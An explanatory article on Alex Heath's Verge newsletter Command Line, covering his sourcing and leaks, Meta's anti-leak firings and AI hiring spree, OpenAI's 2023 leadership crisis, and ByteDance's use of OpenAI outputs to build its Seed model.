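# Command Line: Alex Heath's newsletter at The Verge on technology companies and AI labs, 2023 to 2025

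## What Command Line was and how Heath got his stories

Command Line was a weekly newsletter about the technology industry that Alex Heath wrote for The Verge, an American technology news site owned by Vox Media. The first issue went out on 5 January 2023, and the last one in the newsletter's feed is dated 5 September 2025, shortly before Heath left to start his own publication. He covered a few large companies, above all Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Over time he wrote more about the race among companies to build and sell the most capable AI systems. Much of what he published came from those companies' internal memos, chat messages and recordings of staff meetings, or from people who were not supposed to talk to him.

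Heath was The Verge's deputy editor when he started Command Line. He had joined the site in 2021 after jobs at The Information and Insider, also known as Business Insider (Ahmed, *The Verge debuts new tech newsletter led by Heath*, 2023). His best-known scoop came on 19 October 2021, when he reported that Facebook was about to change its company name, citing one source with direct knowledge (DW, *Facebook plans to change its name, claims report*, 2021). Casey Newton soon confirmed the story with his own sources and added that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not yet settled on a name (Platformer, *Why Facebook is rebranding*). Nine days after Heath's report, Zuckerberg announced that the company would be called Meta (DW, *Facebook rebrands as 'Meta' in new focus on metaverse*, 2021).

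The Verge announced Command Line in January 2023, on the day of its first issue, so accounts that put the launch in 2022 are wrong. A subscription cost $7 a month or $70 a year after a free month. Companies that signed up at least ten people paid $60 a year for each, and readers who didn't pay got an occasional preview. The Verge had already used the name for a daily digest of its top stories, which Sottek (2016) started in *Introducing Command Line, the new Verge newsletter*. That digest later became a consumer technology newsletter called Processor. In *Introducing Command Line, a newsletter about the tech industry's inside conversation*, Heath (2023) promised to break a lot of news and said he wanted each issue to feel "informative, fun, and just a tad gossipy."

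The price fell as The Verge gave subscribers more. In May 2024 The Verge launched Notepad, a newsletter about Microsoft by Tom Warren, and sold it with Command Line for $100 a year. On 3 December 2024 the site introduced a general subscription at $7 a month or $50 a year that included both newsletters, as Tani (2024) reported in *The Verge raises a partial paywall*. A year of the whole site then cost $20 less than a year of Command Line alone had cost at the start.

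Heath had promised to publish on Thursdays, but nine of the ten issues from June to September 2025 in the *Command Line* feed (Heath, 2025) went up on a Friday, one of them 23 minutes after midnight.

### Two issues, eighteen months apart

The issue of 15 December 2023, The Verge's *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI’s tech to build a competitor* (2023), opened with a long investigation based on internal documents from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The next section, "The watercooler", had four short notes on the week's news. In one, Heath said he did not believe an explanation Sam Altman had just given for his brief dismissal as head of OpenAI. "People moves" listed six job changes, including that of an AI infrastructure chief who had left Tesla for Google DeepMind. The issue ended with "Interesting links", which included an OpenAI research paper and a *Wired* article on Zuckerberg's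 estate in Hawaii.

By 13 June 2025 the newsletter had different headings but much the same structure. The Verge's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s AI hiring spree* led with Zuckerberg's campaign to recruit AI researchers, followed by an essay on Apple that Heath wrote after visiting its annual developer conference. Three notes ran under "Elsewhere" and five links under "Link list". The issue had no separate list of job moves, perhaps because the lead story was about people changing jobs.

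The June lead followed up on a Bloomberg scoop, which Heath credited in his second sentence. He added details about how the messages to recruits were worded, who would run which part of the new team, and what his sources said about the state of Meta's models. The Apple essay contained a lot of opinion and little secret information. Subscribers who paid for exclusives were therefore also paying for Heath's judgment of news that others had broken, and the balance between the two varied by issue.

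Command Line's coverage shifted toward AI between its launch and its close. The first issue, *Meta attempts a work culture reset*, led with Meta chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth's efforts to cut down on meetings. The late January 2023 issue covered Donald Trump's return to Facebook, rumors at Twitter and the advertising industry's quarrel with Apple. AI came up in passing, mostly in a few lines about coding tools that Meta was building for its engineers. The Verge filed all ten issues from the summer of 2025 under AI.

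### Why people talked to him

Command Line used both leaks and on-the-record statements, sometimes in the same paragraph. A leak is internal information, such as a memo, chat log or meeting recording, that someone gives a reporter without the company's permission. When people speak on the record, they understand that the reporter may publish what they say under their names. A conversation could be only partly on the record. When Altman and other OpenAI executives had dinner with a group of reporters in August 2025, Heath told his readers that everything was on the record except what was said over dessert.

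Heath described his dealings with leakers in a January 2026 interview with the investor Hunter Walk, titled *I deeply regret not paying more attention to AI as a field*. He said people share what they shouldn't because they feel slighted, want to force a change, or like to gossip. He thought that companies affected by leaks underrate gossip as a motive.

The list isn't complete. In February 2023 Heath himself reported, first in Command Line and then in The Verge's *Meta found a leaker who shared details about its unannounced VR headsets*, that a months-long investigation at Meta had traced drawings and specifications of its headsets to someone who had asked a YouTuber for money in return. (Heath knew this from an internal post by Bosworth, so the news that Meta had caught a leaker was also a leak.)

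Heath told Walk that a source's motive did not much affect how far he trusted them, so long as they brought facts he could verify, such as internal documents or chat logs. He still always tried to corroborate what he was given, and he assumed from the start that a new source had the worst intentions. His view of motive seems right when the question is whether a document is genuine, but motive can also affect which documents a source hands over. An engineer with a grudge can pass on the one damaging chat log out of fifty and leave the reporter with a false picture of the other forty-nine. Documents therefore protect a reporter against invention much better than against selective leaking, and the remedy for selective leaking is to ask other people, including the company. Heath did this in the ByteDance story, where he sent the company a detailed list of the facts he meant to publish and printed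 its reply.

Heath's knowledge of the companies helped him get stories. For roughly ten years his ambition had been to cover social media better than any other journalist, he told Walk, and for a while he knew Facebook's organization chart better than many of its own employees did. A journalist who knows a company's structure can tell whether a source is in a position to know something, and whom to call next. The late-January 2023 issue has a small example. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, had visited Twitter's offices, and employees were saying that Elon Musk might make him chief executive. Heath looked into the meeting and reported the rumor, along with his finding that the two men had discussed business ideas but not the job.

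Heath also asked for tips in every issue, at first by email or phone and later through the encrypted messaging app Signal. He addressed the request to people who were likely to be upset or in demand that week. In late February 2023, after Amazon had ordered staff back to the office, he asked its employees for their thoughts. In June 2025, he asked to hear from AI researchers with "a juicy job offer."

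Readers had to work out from Heath's phrasing how sure he was of a given claim. In that February 2023 issue, he wrote that he could confirm a new round of layoffs at Meta. He had been "told" that the company planned to announce them in March, after paying out bonuses, and he "wouldn't be surprised" if the number came close to the 11,000 of the previous round. A careful reader could distinguish these three levels of confidence. Other items gave much less information about his sourcing. The same issue reported the departures of two Meta vice presidents with only the words "per sources", without saying how many sources there were or how they knew.

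### Meta's campaign against leaks

No company supplied Heath with more material than Meta. In November 2021, he explained in an article for The Verge (2021) why the company leaked so much. Facebook had always been unusually open with its staff. Employees could read widely on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook, and one newcomer to the hardware group was amazed to find detailed plans for unannounced products he wasn't working on. The workforce had also grown from 17,000 at the end of 2016 to more than 68,000. Such openness is harder to manage when tens of thousands of people, rather than a few thousand, can see the same post and any of them can copy it.

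By January 2025 many of those people were angry. Zuckerberg had loosened the company's rules on content, ended its diversity programs and announced layoffs of "low-performers". On 30 January he held the year's first all-staff meeting, and Meta had changed the format to limit leaks. It switched off comments on the live stream and skipped questions that might prove "unproductive" if they got out, The Independent reported. Zuckerberg explained to staff, "We try to be really open and then everything I say leaks," and added, "It sucks." In audio of the meeting that 404 Media obtained, he said he wanted to create value and not destroy it by talking about things that would inevitably leak.

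Heath published an account of the meeting almost immediately. Bosworth linked to it in an internal group called "Let's Fix Meta" and wrote that he shared his colleagues' sense of loss about the old format, but that the story showed changing it had been "the right call."

The same day, Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, sent staff a memo that Heath also obtained. Heath published it in *Meta warns that it will fire leakers in leaked memo* (January 2025), a news story for the site, separate from the newsletter. In the memo, Rosen warned that Meta would take "appropriate action, including termination" against anyone it identified as a leaker, and said it had recently parted with employees who had leaked confidential information and taken sensitive documents. Pringle asked Meta for comment for *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (2025) and got no immediate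 response.

About a week later, Command Line covered the story in The Verge's *Meta CTO says the company is working to ‘catch’ leakers*. Heath had a recording of a question-and-answer session in which Bosworth told employees that the company was "making progress on catching people." Bosworth said employees leak because they believe publicity will pressure management to change course, but "the opposite is more likely." He said Meta had always played "the repeat game," meaning that it weighs a decision by the behavior it will encourage later. By his reasoning, if management gives way after one leak, employees learn that leaking works and leak more, so management should refuse even where the leakers may have a point.

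This reasoning about incentives is sound, but it applies to only one of the three motives Heath lists. An employee who leaks to force a change has less reason to do so if leaks never change anything. But an employee who feels slighted, or who enjoys being the one who knows, gets satisfaction from the leak itself, even if Meta refuses to change course. Firing people does make leaking riskier for all three kinds of employee, which Meta did next.

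On 27 February Heath published *Meta is firing about 20 employees for leaking information*, another news story rather than an issue of Command Line. In a statement given exclusively to The Verge, Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold said an investigation had led the company to dismiss "roughly 20" employees for sharing confidential information outside it, and "we expect there will be more." He added that leaking was against the rules "no matter the intent." Heath noted that Meta had not disclosed who the employees were, what they had leaked or to whom.

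No public evidence shows that the twenty were Heath's sources. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg Threatens to Fire Meta Leakers, Says (Leaked) Meta Memo* noted that the contents of the January all-hands went to Business Insider and *The New York Times* as well as The Verge, and 404 Media had its own audio. The twenty could have been talking to one or more of these outlets, or to a competitor. Meta is the only source for the figure of twenty.

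The statement also reached Heath differently from the memo. Rosen had written the memo for employees, and somebody leaked it, whereas Arnold spoke on the record, and Meta chose the outlet and the timing. Meta had dismissed about one in 3,500 of its more than 70,000 employees, and few of the others would have noticed unless they read about it. A site that had just published their chief executive's private remarks was a good place to reach them. The news was still worth publishing, and Heath reported it alongside the company's poor morale, but his exclusive also helped Meta deter other employees from leaking.

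It is harder to say whether the deterrence worked, because nobody outside Meta has a count of leaks before and after the firings. Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, doubted that it would. He quoted a reader at Netflix who said that the company has virtually no barriers to leaking and almost no leaks, because its people don't want to leak. That is one employee's view of Netflix, though it fits the mood at Meta that winter. Gazetteer SF's *Meta is assembling a new team to hunt down leakers* reported that Meta later advertised for staff to "hunt for insider threats", so the company evidently expected leaks to continue. On 26 June 2025, four months after the firings, Bosworth answered questions at another all-hands, and Heath published his words in Command Line by 11:10 that night.

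## Meta's attempt to catch up in AI

On 18 January 2024 The Verge published Heath's interview with Zuckerberg, *Mark Zuckerberg's new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*, on its main website rather than in Command Line. Zuckerberg said Meta now meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He had no date for it and no "one-sentence, pithy definition." Heath saved part of the conversation for Command Line subscribers and published it that month, along with an internal note by Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer.

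Along with setting the new goal, Meta moved its research group, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), from Bosworth's part of the company to Cox's, where another team was building generative AI products for Meta's apps. Heath wrote that the two teams would now sit in the same part of the company. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) called the change a merger, but Heath's description fits the evidence better. Cox wrote to staff only about "moving FAIR and GenAI closer together", and Zuckerberg still listed FAIR as a separate team in June 2025.

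Zuckerberg said that by the end of 2024 Meta would own more than 340,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the industry's first choice for building generative AI, and almost 600,000 AI chips in all. In an Instagram video the same day, he gave the H100 figure as 350,000. Heath compared this with outside research estimating that Meta received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and at least three times as many as any other company. SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024) estimated that the purchases would cost more than $9 billion. Charles King, an analyst quoted in the article, thought they showed how rich Meta was but were little indication of whether its plans would work, a view that looked right eighteen months later.

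Zuckerberg said one reason he announced the goal was that "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems." Heath remarked that Zuckerberg was openly saying what usually goes unsaid. Kahn also saw the announcement as partly an effort to attract researchers, and recalled that Jerome Pesenti, Meta's head of AI until 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble". At the time, Heath considered pay of more than $1 million a year for a researcher strikingly high.

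### Playing down the dangers

The interview also drew criticism in Ars Technica's *Zuckerberg's AGI remarks follow trend of downplaying AI dangers* (2024). Zuckerberg had argued to Heath that the models released so far had done no catastrophic damage, and that the companies with the biggest early leads were often the ones calling loudest for guardrails on everyone else. He said some of them were surely sincere about safety, but called it "a hell of a thing" how well their position suited their business.

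I think the critics were mostly right here, if only because the argument about damage concerns the wrong systems.

Even if the chatbots of 2023 were harmless, the AGI that Zuckerberg had just promised to build could still be dangerous. His point about motives is fair, but it applies to Meta too. Heath argued in the article that open models would spread Meta's influence, and that Zuckerberg alone would decide whether to release an AGI because he controls the company's voting stock. Zuckerberg said he leaned toward open source but would not commit to it, because "you don't want to be locked into doing something because you said you would."

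In April 2024, Heath built an issue of Command Line around a second interview with Zuckerberg, *Q&A: Mark Zuckerberg on winning the AI race*. This time Zuckerberg said that nothing Meta or its rivals would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. He also expected Meta to be "probably ahead of where everyone else is" with Llama 4, the large language model due after the one it was then releasing.

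By the summer of 2025, Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations, critics had accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures for it, and Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version, as Fortune recounted. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in steps before it answers, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and two Chinese developers did. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's CTO, explained Llama 4's problems a year later to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. A lab normally has some people improving the current model and others exploring different methods for later ones. Bosworth said Meta had put all its exploratory work into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", which left nothing to draw on for Llama 4, and Meta's ample chips and money couldn't make up for that.

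### June 2025: the hiring spree

Meta's first remedy was another reorganization. On 27 May 2025, Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported on a memo in which Cox split the company's AI work between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg broke the news that Zuckerberg was assembling a new team himself and planned to put more than $10 billion into Scale AI, which supplies training data, as TechCentral's *Zuckerberg bets big on artificial general intelligence* (2025) relayed.

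In his 13 June issue, Heath reported that Zuckerberg was cold-messaging researchers by email or WhatsApp, mentioning their past work and asking for 15 minutes of their time. Dozens of people at Google alone had received such a message, and some wondered whether it was really from him. Those who took the call heard that they would be free to make risky bets, backed by Meta's audience and computing budget. They would also sit near Zuckerberg at headquarters, where staff had already moved the desks. Some offers were well into eight figures.

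The most expensive recruit was Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive. Meta hired him as part of a deal to invest $14.3 billion in his company, which Heath priced at "14 Instagrams". Heath also reported that Zuckerberg had tried and failed to hire Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, who then received a bigger title and a direct line to Google's chief executive.

Heath's sources told him that Llama had fallen so far behind that Meta's product teams had recently discussed using other companies' models. This mattered more than the pay. Heath thought such a move "highly unlikely to happen", but noted that Meta's internal coding tool already ran on Anthropic's model, Claude. He didn't say how many sources he had or which teams they meant, and the issue included no response from Meta. The claim is still believable because it fits the trouble with Llama 4 that others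 described and explains why a company with its own models would pay so much to start again.

The next issue, on 20 June, was about companies Zuckerberg had tried to buy. *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence* credited The Information and CNBC with first reporting the talks with Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's startup, and Bloomberg with first reporting those with Perplexity, an AI search company. Heath added the talks with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. None of the talks had reached a formal offer, because the two sides disagreed about price, strategy or other things. The companies declined to comment or didn't reply in time.

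Fortune later wrote of "rebuffed attempts" to acquire Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity. Both accounts can be true, since a founder can turn a buyer down long before anyone draws up an offer. Heath's wording is more careful, and it also suits both parties, because Meta avoids a public rejection and the startup doesn't have to explain to its investors why it refused a particular sum. Six days later, a founder spoke under his own name. When Heath asked Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the video company Runway, about his recent talks with Zuckerberg, Valenzuela said that Runway would stay independent "for now".

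For the 20 June issue, Heath also interviewed Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business and had just come from his first meeting with Wang. Himel said that people used Meta's glasses first for audio, then for photos and videos, and third for AI. He said much of what went into the Llama models was of no use on glasses, but he badly wanted models that could understand video from the wearer's point of view.

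### The $100 million signing bonuses

In mid-June, Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI employees "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in pay, but that none of OpenAI's best people had gone. Heath thought Altman sounded rattled. Altman also warned that paying so much upfront was bad for a company's culture, which Heath found odd because OpenAI had just spent $6.5 billion to hire the designer Jony Ive and a small hardware team.

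Bosworth replied at the all-hands meeting on 26 June, which Heath covered in *Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI*. "Sam is just being dishonest here," Bosworth told staff. He said that Meta was making very large offers, but only to "a very, very small number" of senior leaders, and that these were not sign-on bonuses but "all these different things". He also said that Altman was making counteroffers. He thought Altman was complaining because Meta was succeeding, with "quite a few more in the pipeline". Meta declined to comment on the meeting.

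Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, called the $100 million sign-on "fake news", but his denial covers little beyond his own contract. Bosworth's answer was also limited. He disputed what the money was called and how many people were offered it, but never said that the figure was too high. He accused Altman of implying that Meta made such offers to everyone, though the podcast remarks quoted in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025) don't go that far.

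In July, according to The Decoder (2025), Wired reported that Meta had offered pay packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year and some stock that vested immediately. At least ten such offers had reportedly gone to OpenAI staff. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reported that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the statements about pay false and said people had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place".

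In his 1 August issue, Heath reported that Meta had modeled its offers on executive pay, according to people who had seen them. The stock depended on hitting performance targets, unlike the grants most employees of big technology companies get, and Meta could take money back from anyone who left early, "including the hefty signing bonus". So there were signing bonuses, despite what Bosworth had told his staff, though Heath gave no amount. His account is hard to reconcile with Wired's report of immediately vesting stock. The two outlets may have heard about different offers, or Meta may have had the right to reclaim stock that had already vested.

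Altman was probably right that a few people could earn $100 million or more by moving to Meta, but wrong or imprecise to call it a signing bonus. Nobody outside the two companies can be certain without seeing a contract.

Reports from that month suggest Meta was winning. Two days after Bosworth spoke of his pipeline, The Information reported that four more OpenAI researchers were going to Meta, and Gurman and Wagner (2025) followed for Bloomberg. Entrepreneur's *'I'll Fight to Keep Every One of You'* counted eight departures in two weeks. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told colleagues it felt as if someone had broken into their home, and OpenAI began to revise its pay, which led to large bonuses for some staff in August. By December Chen was calmer, telling an interviewer that Meta "went after a lot of people quite unsuccessfully" and that half of his direct reports had turned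 it down, according to Fortune (2025). Both accounts can be true, because Zuckerberg asked a great many people and most seem to have said no, but those who said yes included several who had built OpenAI's reasoning models.

### "Personal superintelligence"

At the end of July 2025 Zuckerberg published an essay promising everyone a "personal superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* complained that Zuckerberg didn't explain how it would help humanity. Heath thought the essay made sense as business strategy. "Meta has given up on trying to beat ChatGPT at its own game," he wrote on 1 August in *Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' plan*.

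Meta had spent a year pushing its assistant, Meta AI, into nearly every app it owned, but ChatGPT had kept growing. Zuckerberg now predicted that people would spend "less time in productivity software, and more time creating and connecting." Heath argued that if OpenAI's product did people's work for them, Meta could fill the time they saved with better-targeted ads, more absorbing videos (some AI-generated) and artificial characters to talk to. He called this "potentially dystopian" and well suited to what Meta does best.

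Heath presented this as reading between the lines, but he also had Cox's statement to employees at the June all-hands that Meta would not "go right after ChatGPT" by helping people write work emails, and would concentrate on entertainment, friends and daily life. Cox's reason was that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, but they used it much less deeply than people used ChatGPT, and the separate Meta AI app had only 450,000 daily users, many of whom needed it to manage their glasses. Heath added that Zuckerberg and his deputies were making the same pitch to recruits. Within days, TechBriefly (2025) described the essay as a strategic shift after a failure to compete with ChatGPT.

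This account of Meta's thinking in mid-2025 holds up well. As late as July 2026, Bosworth told Kantrowitz that OpenAI and Anthropic were chasing business customers, while Meta's main focus was "100%" on helping consumers in their lives. But the retreat from productivity was temporary, or at least partial. In October 2026, Meta released models for "personal and professional agents", along with a coding product for subscribers and test results in law and finance. Zuckerberg's wording had left room for this, since an assistant that "can help us achieve" our goals will eventually have to help with work.

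### What became of Heath's predictions

On 13 June 2025 Heath expected Wang to become "chief AI officer" and Meta to unveil the new lab within a few weeks. A week later he expected the announcement "as soon as next week". It came on 30 June, the Monday after that week. Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo obtained by Goldman (2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*). The memo named Wang as Chief AI Officer and listed 11 new researchers, seven of whom had worked on OpenAI's models. The list included Jack Rae of Google DeepMind, as Heath had said it would, but the memo didn't confirm that Rae would lead pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

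Heath was less accurate about Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. He had written that Friedman and Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, would run the Meta AI assistant together and report to Wang. In his memo, Zuckerberg instead said that Friedman would lead the whole lab in partnership with Wang and take charge of products and applied research. He didn't mention Gross. The accuracy of these forecasts depended more on Heath's sources than on his judgment, because people at Meta had already made most of the decisions when he wrote.

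The forecast that Meta was "highly unlikely" to use rivals' models was Heath's own judgment, and it has held up less well. When Kantrowitz suggested in July 2026 that Meta wouldn't rent a model, Bosworth replied, "No, we do rent models", and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as suppliers. His clearest example was internal software development, where Heath had already found Claude in use, so it doesn't quite prove Heath wrong about the products that Meta's users see. But Bosworth had just been asked about Apple's deal to build its assistant on Google's Gemini, and he replied that Meta used "lots of different models" and wanted to give consumers the best one. Renting rivals' models had seemed humiliating in 2025, but by then it was ordinary purchasing. Bosworth added that a company with a competitive model of its own can also bargain over the price of other companies' models.

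In his memo, Zuckerberg aimed to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Meta released the lab's first model under a new name on 8 April 2026, announcing it in *Introducing Muse Spark*. It was a reasoning model, which Meta had lacked the summer before. An improved version followed on 9 July, when Kantrowitz still suggested to Bosworth that the leading model "hasn't shown up yet". Bosworth answered that he was confident Meta would get where it needed to be.

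By autumn Meta was close to its rivals. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, introduced two larger models and claimed that the company had gone from rebuilding its technology to "pushing the frontier" in fourteen months. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reported that the stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, completed 13.1% of the tasks in a strict test of legal work, against 8.6% for the nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 57.5% to 46.3% on a test of long software projects, though Meta cautioned that the conditions weren't the same for every model. Opus 5.5 did better on a test of rebuilding a program from scratch, by 70.5% to 59%, and was two points ahead, at 58, on the general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

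Meta's strongest claim is now about price. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (9 November 2026) presented Muse Ember. Meta estimates that it equals the best score of Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model at about a third of the cost.

With the new models, Meta has also changed what it says about danger. In April 2024, Zuckerberg said he saw no existential risk in anything the industry would build in the following year. In its October 2026 documentation for Muse Wonder Full, Meta doesn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, reaches the company's own high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. With safeguards, Meta rates the risk as "moderate or lower".

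## OpenAI's leadership crisis, ByteDance's copying and the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, two months before Zuckerberg told Heath about his plans for AGI. The next day Heath reported that the board was already discussing Altman's return as chief executive, and Reuters relayed his report within the day (Kaur (2023), in *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO*). Heath published this story and its follow-ups on The Verge's main site, not in Command Line. Nilay Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, shared the byline on several of them.

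### Altman's firing and return

The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023) cited "multiple people familiar with the matter" who confirmed the talks. One of them said Altman was "ambivalent" about returning and would want significant governance changes. A source close to Altman said the board had agreed in principle to resign and let him return along with Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who had quit in protest. The source said the board had then "waffled" and missed a 5PM deadline, after which many employees were set to resign. OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment, and Microsoft, its largest investor, declined to comment.

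On Sunday morning, Heath updated the story to say that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told employees the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return. At 9:21 that evening, after another 5PM deadline had passed, he updated the story again to say that the deal had failed. The board had instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in one weekend. Patel and Heath published a separate story headlined "Sam Altman isn't coming back to OpenAI".

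Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, but on Monday Heath and Patel reported in The Verge's *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) that the move wasn't settled. Their sources called it a "holding pattern", meant to give Microsoft an answer before the stock market opened. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported this account the same day, saying on television that he was open to OpenAI's people staying at OpenAI or joining Microsoft. By then Ilya Sutskever, the director who had led the move against Altman, had signed a letter from employees asking the board to resign. OpenAI agreed to Altman's return late on Tuesday, and he officially resumed the job eight days later.

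The talks almost certainly took place. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported for Bloomberg on the Sunday that the two sides were stuck on the board's makeup and role. The board's supposed agreement to resign has much weaker support, because Heath's story attributes it to one person from Altman's side. Describing the board as having "waffled" also presupposes that it had agreed.

Casey Newton, who also had sources close to the board, described the same days differently in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. He wrote that Altman's team first demanded the resignation of every director, and that the board won concessions by holding out. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman lost theirs, the departing directors had a say in choosing new directors, and OpenAI promised an independent investigation. The board may simply have been bargaining when Altman's side described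 it as wavering.

The deadlines came from Altman's side too. On Sunday, Patel cited a source close to Altman for the second one. He also explained that the heart emoji employees had posted the night before were meant to show how many would follow Altman to a new company. Altman was working that weekend with advisers including a well-known crisis-communications manager. A negotiating deadline is news, but publishing it also helps the party that set it. At least one private exchange suggests that Altman was less sure than his deadlines implied. When he asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune (2026)).

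The claim that the board had "agreed in principle to resign" was about the board's intentions, so it needed a source who knew the board's side. Heath did tell readers that his source was close to Altman, so they could take that into account. He could not print the account of the three directors who still opposed Altman because they had not answered The Verge by Monday.

Heath's sources were right that Sutskever played a central part in Altman's firing, but less reliable on the reason, which they took to be a power struggle between OpenAI's researchers and its product teams. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that all four who fired Altman had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them (Fortune (2024)). In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said a pattern of behavior, not any single action, had led to the firing (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of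 the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had sent the independent directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

In their Monday story, Heath and Patel had reported that Shear couldn't get the board's detailed reasoning in writing. Sutskever's memo would have answered many of his questions.

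In an interview for The Verge on 29 November 2023, Heath asked Altman why the board had fired him. Altman repeatedly declined to say, but he did say that some of the directors had called him on the Saturday morning after the firing to ask whether he would discuss coming back. Murati, who was also on the call with Heath, said of the firing, "We don't know. You'd have to ask Ilya that." She later testified that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each other, which is close to what Sutskever had written.

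### The Q* letter

The night after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters published a more alarming explanation for his firing. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board to warn that a discovery could threaten humanity. The discovery concerned Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that could solve simple math problems and that some people at OpenAI thought might be a step toward AGI. Reuters had been unable to see the letter, which its two sources described as one item in a longer list of grievances.

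Reuters reported that Murati had told OpenAI staff that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". The Verge published a denial in *Turmoil at OpenAI*, its running coverage by Porter, Heath, Patel and others, in a short item bylined to Heath alone. "A person familiar with the matter" told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that the company's research progress had played no part in the firing. Heath also had a statement from OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, who said Murati's message to staff had only described what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. Another version of Reuters' text includes OpenAI's explanation.

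The Verge's source was very probably right about the cause of the firing. Heath had one anonymous source against Reuters' two, but Newton then reported independently that the board had never received a letter about Q*, and sworn accounts from Toner and Sutskever point to concerns about Altman's honesty and management. Researchers could still have written a letter that never reached the directors. Altman effectively acknowledged Q* a week later, when he told Heath that the news about it was an "unfortunate leak".

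### ByteDance and Project Seed

In the 15 December 2023 issue of Command Line, Heath reported that ByteDance had secretly used OpenAI's technology to build its own large language model. The project was codenamed Seed.

The basic technique is distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of another. A developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can do this through an API, the paid connection that lets another company's software use a model, without access to the strong model's code or internal settings. The new model picks up some of the strong model's ability at a much lower cost, because the developer doesn't have to pay people to write the examples.

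OpenAI's terms allowed customers to use its models' output in their products, but not "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services." ByteDance bought its access through Microsoft, which had the same rule.

Heath reported in The Verge that, according to internal ByteDance documents, the Seed team had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of development, including training and evaluating the model. Team members used the API so heavily that they regularly reached their maximum allowance. Heath had also seen conversations on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging platform, in which employees discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization". A few months before the story, ByteDance had ordered the team to stop using GPT-generated text at any stage of development, around the time Chinese regulators approved the release of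 Seed through a chatbot called Doubao. A person with firsthand knowledge told Heath that the company said it wanted to keep everything legal, "but they really just don't want to get caught."

The team was under a lot of pressure, with orders to match GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023 and GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's co-founder, followed its progress closely. Employees had to sign separate nondisclosure agreements to work on the project.

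ByteDance spokesperson Jodi Seth admitted part of this, saying the team had used GPT-generated data early on to annotate the model and had removed it from the training data around the middle of the year. She added that Microsoft had licensed ByteDance to use the GPT APIs, that ByteDance used them for products outside China, and that Doubao ran on a model the company had developed itself.

Her admission covers the most important point. A new model trained on GPT's labels learns GPT's judgments, even if GPT wrote none of the text. The license is a poor defense, because it came with the rule that ByteDance was accused of breaking. The main disagreement is about how much copying there was and when it stopped. Heath's sources told him that employees were still using the API to evaluate the model behind Doubao. That wouldn't put GPT's text into the training data, but it would help the team decide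 what to improve. Seth's published statement doesn't address this use of the API.

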